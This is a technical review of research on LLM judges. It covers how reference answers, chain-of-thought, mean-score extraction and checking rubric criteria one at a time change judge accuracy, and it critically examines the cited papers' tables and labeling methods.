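In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions that finance professionals wrote. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024, and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The question is how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. In the reference answer, the expert spreads the $21,000 total over two years, at $10,500 a year, and counts nine months of that as the 2023 expense, which comes to $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of this so far, so she also records the remaining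 $4,875 as owed.

Suppose one answer gives an expense of $3,000 because that is what Abigail paid, and another gives $7,875. Both can sound professional, but a judge with the reference answer only has to look for $7,875. A judge that writes its own reference also benefits from attempting the problem before it reads answers that might mislead it.

The same step can do harm if the judge's reference answer is wrong. If the judge misses that the lease began in April, its reference answer will be $10,500. It may then reject the correct answer and accept any answer with the same mistake.

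Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when the task has several good answers. Suppose the instruction is to name a European capital and the river it stands on, and the reference is "Paris, on the Seine". A judge that relies on similarity to the reference will choose "Paris, on the Rhine", which is wrong, over "Vienna, on the Danube", which is correct.

### The first test, on mathematics

Reference-guided grading goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems it could solve by itself. The answers in the prompt seemed to mislead it.

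In one experiment, GPT-4 compared two weak models' answers to 10 mathematics questions, judging each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, 14 of the 20 verdicts called an incorrect answer correct. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 was prompted to solve the problem itself before grading, but it often repeated mistakes from the answers it could see. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate request, without the answers, and then received its own solution as a reference for grading.

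The drop from 14 to 3 is large even for such a small sample. The drop from 6 to 3 is only about one standard error, so the test doesn't establish that a separate request is better than solving the problem in the same prompt. The test also counted only wrong acceptances, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had no failures.

The reference answers were less reliable than this result suggests. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the GPT-4 reference answers for MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

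### Telling the judge how to use the reference

On LLMBar, adding a self-written reference to a prompt with rules raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than two points. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, argue that such prompts show the judge a reference without explaining what to do with it. They wrote two prompts that do explain:

- RefEval tells the judge that the reference is effective and factually correct. The judge should check facts against it, compare how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The prompt also repeats general requirements, such as following the instruction precisely and staying brief.
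- RefMatch makes similarity the goal. The judge decides which answer is closer to the reference in meaning and style.

The researchers tested these prompts with 11 open base models as judges, on 1,385 pairs from five datasets. Four are the ones in *ReIFE*, and the fifth, HREF, adds tasks such as rewriting and extracting information. GPT-4o, which was stronger than the judges, wrote the references. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the 11 judges. The baseline is the comparison prompt from LLMBar.

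| Prompt | Writer of the reference | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| New prompt without a reference | None | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | The judge | 84.6 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
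| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

RefEval gains 6.8 points over the baseline. Using GPT-4o's references in the older prompt gains only 1.7 points, so the other 5.1 come from the new instructions. Some of those instructions don't concern the reference, but they can't account for all 5.1 points, because without a reference, the new prompt gains only 1.4 points.

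The largest gain is again on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, at 13.2 points. A warning against content that goes beyond the reference suits those pairs, since many of the wrong answers are long and partly irrelevant. RefEval's 4.3-point gain on InstruSum, where none of the strategies in *ReIFE* significantly beat the baseline, is better evidence that a reference can help beyond LLMBar.

The gain differs greatly between judges:

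| Base model | Baseline | New prompt without a reference | RefEval | RefEval's gain over the baseline | RefEval's gain over the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
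| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 | 17.4 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 | 22.6 | 8.4 |

The four judges that start above 80% gain 0.7 to 4.9 points over the baseline, and the four that start below 70% gain 7.6 to 22.6. For the weakest judges, much of the gain comes from the new prompt rather than the reference. Mistral-7B, for example, gains 14.2 points with the new prompt and no reference.

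Shi and colleagues write that, for every judge, RefEval significantly improves on both prompts that lack a reference. Their figures contradict this for Qwen2.5-14B, which does slightly worse with RefEval than with the new prompt alone, and Llama-3.1-70B's gain of 0.3 points over that prompt is not significant. The figures for individual judges also don't quite match the published means. They average 75.8% for the new prompt and 80.0% for RefEval, which would put the reference's contribution at 4.2 points instead of 5.4.

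In pointwise scoring, where the 11 judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, a version of RefEval also raised their average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The judges agreed with each other more often too: on average, two judges gave the same pairwise verdict 81.4% of the time with RefEval, compared with 76.6% with the new prompt.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own references. Its mean accuracy rose from 86.9% with the baseline to 87.6% with RefEval, but fell to 86.3% with LLMBar's reference prompt and 84.6% with RefMatch. Its own references contain only what it could already produce, unlike references from a stronger model, which add knowledge that a weak judge lacks.

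### References by the judge and by a stronger model

On the four datasets in *ReIFE*, judges averaged 67.7% accuracy with GPT-4o's references and 67.1% with references they wrote themselves. On the adversarial pairs, accuracy was 58.0% and 57.5%. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference of 0.7 points with LLMBar's reference prompt, though self-written references did marginally better on the adversarial pairs. If a stronger model's knowledge were what helps, its references should have worked much better than the judge's own.

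References that the judges wrote themselves significantly lowered accuracy compared with the baseline, by 1.3 points on MT-Bench and 0.8 points on InstruSum. References written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, caused no significant loss on either.

Reference answers made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers they compared, whether GPT-4o or the judge itself wrote the reference. *ReIFE* measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and is 100 when a judge always picks the same answer after a swap. Alpha averaged 46.0 with the baseline, 42.5 with GPT-4o's references and 41.1 with self-written ones.

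The difference between writers may be small partly because these prompts made little use of any reference. Another reason is that the averages mix questions the judge can answer with questions it can't. When the judge can already answer the question, a reference from a stronger model adds little.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues separated these two cases. Their test set has 160 finance questions and the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked each of the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

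Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. Each judge compared 604 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, with no reference, a reference it had written itself or one written by a human. It could reason before giving a verdict, and it voted five times on each pair with the answers in each order. If the verdict changed with the order, the result was a tie.

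The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance.

| Base model | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
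|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The judge's own reference raised kappa by an average of 0.12 on questions the judge had answered correctly and lowered it by 0.07 on questions it had answered incorrectly. No judge gained on the incorrectly answered questions, but the individual losses are uncertain because the margins of error are up to 0.10. Human references raised kappa on these same questions by about 0.55 on average.

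The judge's reference was apparently the same answer that the experts had marked, so some pairs would have included a copy of the reference. This would exaggerate both how much the reference helped and how much it hurt. When the judges marked one answer at a time, their own references changed kappa by an average of only 0.03 on the questions they had missed, and in different directions. Human references still produced large gains for all five judges in this format, so those gains don't depend on comparing pairs.

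Self-written references also added to self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. Taken together, the judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. This gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and a human reference narrowed it.

A good reference can also make up for a weaker model. Qwen2.5 7B with human references often judged better than GPT-4o without them. A user who already has correct answers may therefore gain more by adding them to the prompt than by paying for a larger judge.

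### Judges that overrule the reference

The researchers also edited the human references to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. A judge that strictly followed such a reference would reject every answer without the same error, but the judges still accepted some correct answers. In most of these cases, the judge's reasoning was faulty. For example, it might state that the answer and the reference agreed when they didn't. In others, the judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

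Overruling the reference brings the judge closer to the experts when the reference is wrong, but it is an error when the reference is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests for this error in question answering by replacing the reference with a different answer and checking whether the judge's verdicts follow the new one. Judges were less accurate when the new reference contradicted what they had learned in training. When the researchers chose a new reference that matched what the judge had learned, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original.

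The judges could therefore carry out the comparison, but they prioritized their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. This matters most when the reference contains something the base model can't know, such as a rule that changed after its training. The judge may then reject an up-to-date answer even though the correct information is in its prompt.

### A reference, extended reasoning and self-generated criteria on the same pairs

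*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the judge a reference answer with two other strategies: turning extended reasoning on or off, and having the judge write a short rubric for the task before comparing the answers. It tests them on 1,331 pairs of answers to mainly Chinese legal tasks, which range from recalling a statute to predicting a sentence and drafting an indictment.

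The table shows changes in percentage points. Every judge here except GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B used extended reasoning in the standard setting, so the extended reasoning column compares that setting with a run that had it turned off.

| Base model | Standard accuracy | Adding a reference | Extended reasoning on instead of off | Self-generated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 5.0 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
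| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0 | not tested | 0.6 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 2.8 | not tested | −8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 8.2 | not tested | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 6.6 | −0.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 | not tested | 1.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 4.7 | not tested | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 5.3 | not tested | not tested |

A reference answer raised accuracy for all seven judges that received one, by 5.8 points on average. Extended reasoning added 0.6 points on average, and self-generated criteria lowered accuracy by 1.6, mostly because of Kimi K2.5. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the effect of extended reasoning on any one judge is not clearly different from zero. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-14B were tested with all three methods, and the reference helped both far more than the other two did.

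The likely reason is that only the reference adds information from outside the judge. Extended reasoning and self-generated criteria depend on information already in the base model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rubrics the judges wrote were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that don't address the specific legal issue.

However, the comparison is biased in favor of giving the judge a reference answer, because legal annotators used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the benchmark's labels. A judge that sees the reference therefore sees part of what determined the label, and the gain might be smaller with labels from experts who had never seen the reference answers.

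The effect of a reference also depends on the task. Averaged over the seven judges, it added 8.7 points on legal knowledge, 8.0 on decisions such as predicting a sentence, 7.6 on understanding documents and 2.6 on analysis. On drafting legal documents, it added only 0.2, and four judges did worse. Kimi K2.5 fell the most, from 71.8% to 66.5%, followed by GPT-4o, from 68.5% to 65.3%. There are only 124 drafting pairs, so these losses could be due to chance. But it makes sense that a reference helps less with drafting, because a good indictment can differ from the reference in many ways, while a prison sentence either matches it or doesn't.

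### When quality matters more than presence

On instruction-following tasks, even a mediocre reference can help. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with ones from two weaker models and measured RefEval's accuracy on four of their datasets, in percent:

| Writer of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0 | 72.6 |
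| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| No reference (new prompt) | 83.2 | 71.0 |

Tulu 2 7B is a poor judge, scoring close to chance in *ReIFE*. Yet its references improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o's references. A weak model's answer can show that the instruction asks for a single number or a short list, which is often enough to reject an answer to the wrong question. The stronger judge gained almost nothing from Tulu's references, presumably because it could already tell what the instruction asked for.

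Adding more references helped little. When judges voted using references from several strong models, average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

When the verdict depends on whether an answer is factually correct, judges do worse with a wrong reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken at random from another question, so just having a reference made no clear difference. A wrong reference lowered kappa to 0.21, while GPT-4o's human-checked references raised it to 0.61 and human-written ones raised it to 0.69. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it.

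Correcting references can help strong judges too. Shi and colleagues took 23 of LLMBar's adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged when using its own references, and an expert revised those references without seeing the answers or the labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on all 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about 5 more pairs. Almost any change to the references could have raised GPT-4o's score, because the researchers chose only pairs it had misjudged. But GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose errors were not used to choose the pairs, also gained 1.8 or 1.9 points.

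Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify the references a model writes, which may be enough without writing new ones. But verification alone is enough only when the model's answer is correct, and GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. An expert would have to correct or replace its references for the rest, which are the questions where GPT-4o most needs a reference when it acts as the judge.

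## Experiments on written reasoning and on checking criteria one at a time

Unlike a reference answer, chain-of-thought prompting gives a judge no outside information, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs by 4.2 points and mean accuracy across the 25 base models in *ReIFE* by 0.6 points. But in *RubricEval*, Pan and colleagues found that it raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points. Their experiment also tested whether judges do better with a separate request for each criterion.

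### Using the whole distribution of scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that the effect of chain-of-thought depends partly on how researchers extract the score. Before a language model writes the next piece of text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A judge scoring from 1 to 9 therefore has a probability for each score. Researchers usually keep only the most likely score, but they can instead take the mean by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

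Suppose a judge scores two answers separately and assigns these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 7 | 7.25 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.75 |

The mean for answer A is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.35 = 7.25. The most likely scores are tied, but the judge's mean score is higher for A.

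Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-4o and three much smaller judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. The judges scored each answer separately, scored both answers in one request, or just named the better one. The test pairs came from the four parts of RewardBench (easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and from MT-Bench. They ran every judge in every format on all five sets of pairs, with and without chain-of-thought, and the mean won 92 of the 120 comparisons.

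In separate scoring, the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes almost entirely from ties. Without chain-of-thought, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs. A tie counts as half right, but the mean picked the correct answer on 69% of these pairs. Using the mean on the tied pairs therefore adds about 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points, close to the actual gain of 7.1. When the most likely scores didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

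*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) presents more evidence that a verdict can leave out information present in the judge model. Across 50 judges, the verdicts were right on 48.3% of LLMBar pairs, while classifiers that read the models' internal activations were right on 75.8% or 84.6%, depending on the type of classifier. But the classifiers learn from labeled examples, so part of their accuracy may come from learning what LLMBar's wrong answers look like.

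### How chain-of-thought narrows the scores

When Wang and colleagues used the mean, judges without chain-of-thought (CoT) did better than judges with it in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two scoring formats. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Base model | Most likely score, with CoT | Most likely score, no CoT | Mean, with CoT | Mean, no CoT |
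|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing chain-of-thought adds an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the most likely score.

The researchers' explanation is that written reasoning commits the judge to one assessment. Before the judge writes anything, its probabilities can reflect several assessments of the answer. Once it has written, for example, that the answer is accurate but lacks detail, the score has to fit that sentence, so nearly all the probability goes to one or two scores. In the example above, both answers might then get a 7 with a probability of 0.98, and their mean scores would hardly differ.

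The measured spread fits this account. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without chain-of-thought and 0.3 with it. The spread was also smaller with chain-of-thought in every other format the researchers report for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

Chain-of-thought reduces accuracy mostly in small judges. Without it, GPT-4o's mean scores were only 0.6 points more accurate on RewardBench, and 0.4 points less accurate on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's most likely score, which is what most users of a judge see, was slightly more accurate with chain-of-thought on both benchmarks.

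The small judges needed chain-of-thought when asked to pick the better answer without scoring either one. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus-2-7B's fell from 69.7% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in a single step is too hard for these models. Scoring both answers in one request largely avoided the problem, perhaps because the first score serves as an intermediate step.

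An intermediate step can also make a strong judge less accurate. In ranking several answers at once, GPT-4o was more accurate when it wrote the ranking directly (69.9% on RM-Bench and 86.8% on MT-Bench) than when it first wrote a verdict on every pair (62.4% and 83.7%).

These results are limited evidence about how well judges follow criteria. The prompts only told the judge to consider general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, not task-specific criteria. The researchers also tried only one chain-of-thought prompt for each format, which asked for a short explanation. Averaging the scores over many different explanations might have restored some of the lost spread, but they didn't try this.

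### RubricEval's two-by-two experiment

When a judge receives a whole rubric, one criterion may affect its verdict on another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and defines an ideal judge as one that gives the same verdict on a criterion no matter which other criteria are in the prompt. Judging each criterion in a separate request rules out this interference.

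Pan and colleagues tested separate requests and chain-of-thought together. Their benchmark has 3,486 yes/no judgments, each on whether a model's answer meets one criterion that people wrote or verified. On a sample of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B judged every criterion in four ways. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-32B, no CoT | Qwen2.5-32B, with CoT | GPT-4.1, no CoT | GPT-4.1, with CoT |
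|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 61.0 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per request | 69.0 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 82.2 |

Chain-of-thought raises balanced accuracy by 8.4 to 9.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 6.7 to 7.0 for GPT-4.1. Checking each criterion in a separate request raises it by 7.5 to 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 11.7 to 12.1 for GPT-4.1. The gain from each change is about the same whether or not the other is used, so using both adds 16 to 19 points.

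One criterion in the benchmark is that a list runs from the oldest publication to the newest. With chain-of-thought, the judge can copy out the dates and compare them instead of giving a verdict immediately. If the same request contains six other criteria, the judge may skip that step or pass the list because the answer seems good overall.

The benefit of separate requests depends heavily on the type of instruction. With chain-of-thought, separate requests raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 83.5% on conversations with several turns, but only from 79.7% to 81.5% on instructions with a system prompt, which sets rules for the whole conversation. On the hard system-prompt criteria, both judges did better with all the criteria in one request if they used chain-of-thought. GPT-4.1 scored 67.4% that way and 63.2% with separate requests. These results are in the appendix of Pan and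 colleagues' paper and contradict their statement that separate requests are better for every instruction type at both levels of difficulty.

### How the labels could inflate these gains

Models produced RubricEval's labels in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged all the criteria for an answer in one request. The researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
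2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion again with closer attention to that criterion, and wrote a rationale. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the easy subset.
3. For the rest, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four rationales and gave their own verdicts. Where these two agreed, their verdict became the label. These 1,452 items form the hard subset.

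Two people then labeled a random sample of 160 items and agreed with 85.0% of the models' labels. This agreement is substantial, but the 15% disagreement is about as large as the effects the experiment measured. Random label errors would make the four setups look more alike, but the errors would make them look more different if a judge that writes a rationale tends to make the same mistakes as the models that produced the labels.

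The procedure favors the winning setup in two ways. The first step kept only criteria that at least one of the four models got wrong when judging the whole rubric at once, which makes whole-rubric judging look worse than it would in ordinary use. The second step took the easy labels from focused judgments with rationales. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on the easy items when it judged them one at a time with chain-of-thought, but it had taken part in both steps, so it was close to repeating the verdicts that had set the labels.

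Qwen2.5-32B did not help make the labels, and the four models still disagreed on the hard subset after the second step. The gains there are therefore better evidence. The table shows them in percentage points.

| Change | Qwen2.5-32B, easy | Qwen2.5-32B, hard | GPT-4.1, easy | GPT-4.1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding CoT, one criterion per request | 8.3 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Adding CoT, all criteria in one request | 11.2 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
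| Separate requests, with CoT | 10.8 | 5.2 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Separate requests, no CoT | 13.7 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 5.5 |

Chain-of-thought helps about as much on the hard subset as on the easy one. The gain from separate requests falls by more than half on the hard subset, which is consistent with the labeling having inflated it. The gain could also fall because some hard criteria are ambiguous and judging them separately would not help. Even the hard labels may favor chain-of-thought somewhat, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read written rationales before deciding.

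Pan and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 judged the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B to instructions from a benchmark called CFBench. With all criteria in one request and no chain-of-thought, GPT-5.1 scored the answers 55% and GPT-4o scored them 80%, a gap of 25 points. With chain-of-thought and a separate request for each criterion, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%, a gap of 12 points. A benchmark score would therefore depend less on which model was the judge. The smaller gap doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, because judges can also converge on the same mistakes.

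### Separate requests tested against human labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeats the comparison between separate requests and whole rubrics, using labels from human raters. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine datasets. Two datasets, which cover chemistry answers and medical advice, have yes/no criteria. The other seven cover essays by English learners, dialogues and general answers, and mostly use rating scales. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell with separate requests.

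| Base model | Chemistry | Medical advice | Learner essays | All nine sets | All except essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9 | −0.5 | −5.9 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.7 | −0.5 | −6.1 | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −2.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The two setups differed significantly in only four of the 27 combinations of judge and set, two in each direction. They were equivalent to within five points in 16, and the other seven were inconclusive. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two large losses on the essays remained significant.

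Those losses probably come more from harsh scoring than from confusion between criteria. All three judges scored the essays well below the human raters. When Luna was given the whole rubric, its average shortfall shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05, which by itself makes more of its scores agree with the labels.

Separate requests changed many of Luna's verdicts but didn't make it more accurate overall. Its verdicts under separate requests and a whole-rubric request differed on 24.3% of items, compared with 13.8% when it received the same whole-rubric request again for a sample of those items.

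This result differs sharply from the 7.5 to 12 points in RubricEval. Selection and labeling probably account for much of the difference, because in this study the human labels don't depend on either setup and the researchers didn't select criteria on which whole-rubric judges disagreed. The newer judges also reasoned before every verdict, and the researchers didn't test any of them without reasoning. With longer reasoning, a judge may give each criterion enough attention even in a shared request, although RubricEval's short rationales did not reduce the benefit of separate requests.

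Older judges may benefit more from checking criteria one at a time. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of answers about images, had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers on several criteria. GPT-4o did clearly worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one request, even though the prompt told it to analyze each one independently. The paper attributes this to each verdict becoming part of the text that the next one builds on, so the model tends to prefer the same answer on every criterion.

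This tendency resembles the halo effect in human raters, but judges don't necessarily show it more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with two human raters on two sets of school essays. It measured the correlation that remained between scores for different traits after a statistical adjustment. On one set, the correlation was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans. On the other, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. An earlier comparison in the study suggested the opposite because the judges and the humans used different scales.

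Judging criteria one at a time may also slightly increase a judge's bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. This bias was slightly stronger when each request covered one criterion than when it covered all of them. Pombal and colleagues suggest that the narrow scope makes a failure easier to rationalize.

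### The cost of separate requests

The collections behind RubricEval average 4.8 criteria per instruction, so judging each criterion separately takes almost five times as many requests. Pan and colleagues give no token counts or prices, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives them for 5,003 separate requests and 1,021 whole-rubric requests. Each cell of the table lists the figure for separate requests first.

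| Base model | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.1 / 3.9 | 0.87 / 0.57 | $1.84 / $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.0 / 3.7 | 3.30 / 2.33 | $20.59 / $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.2 / 3.7 | 4.25 / 2.94 | $4.18 / $3.40 | 1.23 |

Cost rises much less than the number of requests, mainly because output tokens make up most of the bill and the judge reasons about every criterion in either setup. Providers also charge less for opening text that many requests share, which lowered the price of the repeated instructions for Luna and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because its whole-rubric requests went to more expensive hosting companies. The ratio would have been 1.56 at DeepSeek's own list prices.

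Chain-of-thought adds output tokens to every request, so its relative cost is highest for a judge that would otherwise write only "yes" or "no".

### Why the results on chain-of-thought conflict

Whether chain-of-thought helps a judge depends partly on the task format. Wang and colleagues used the same judges and pairs in both formats, and chain-of-thought hurt the small judges when they scored answers but helped them when they named a winner. Format can't be the only factor, because judges also named a winner on LLMBar, where chain-of-thought sharply lowered PaLM 2's accuracy.

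Chain-of-thought may have helped in RubricEval because each verdict concerned one narrow, checkable requirement, but this is conjecture. A judge that reasons about such a criterion has something definite to look for, while a judge that reasons about overall quality has no such target, and its reasoning can lead it to prefer the more polished answer. However, RubricEval's gains from chain-of-thought were just as large when the judge received all the criteria at once, and none of these studies compares narrow and general criteria on the same answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that chain-of-thought added less when the prompt already contained detailed criteria.

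The scoring rule explains part of the conflict. The loss of spread matters when the result is based on the mean of the scores, which is why removing chain-of-thought helped so much more with the mean. It doesn't matter for a single yes/no verdict, because if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", which exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the more likely verdict. Narrowing the probabilities therefore does no harm in RubricEval's format unless the reasoning also changes which verdict is more likely. But the scoring rule can't explain the losses on LLMBar, because the researchers there used only the judge's written verdict.

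Evidence is mixed on whether chain-of-thought hurts judges more when the worse answer is more polished. On LLMBar, chain-of-thought hurt GPT-4 less on the natural pairs than on the adversarial ones, and Zeng and colleagues saw judges favor the superficially better answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o are consistent with this. On the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, some of which come from LLMBar, GPT-4o did better without chain-of-thought in all three formats, by 1.1 to 4.6 points with the mean. But the pattern doesn't hold for judges in general. In *ReIFE*, chain-of-thought made almost no difference to average accuracy on the adversarial pairs and lowered it slightly on the natural ones.

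The base model's strength alone has no consistent effect. On LLMBar, chain-of-thought hurt GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the two strongest judges, and slightly helped two weak ones. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers, it hurt the weak ones most. In RubricEval, both the stronger and the weaker judge gained. Strength seems to matter mainly in combination with the format, as when a small model has to compare two answers in one step.

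Chain-of-thought can also change which verdicts a judge tends to give without improving its ability to tell good answers from bad. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judges a claim with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicts. Judges often picked a side anyway. When they first had to list the evidence for and against, the four judges corrected 42% to 55% of these errors. But one judge that avoided 17 such errors also wrongly reported a conflict in 11 new cases. A similar shift can raise balanced accuracy if a judge starts out too lenient, and Pan and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for satisfied and violated criteria in their two-by-two test.

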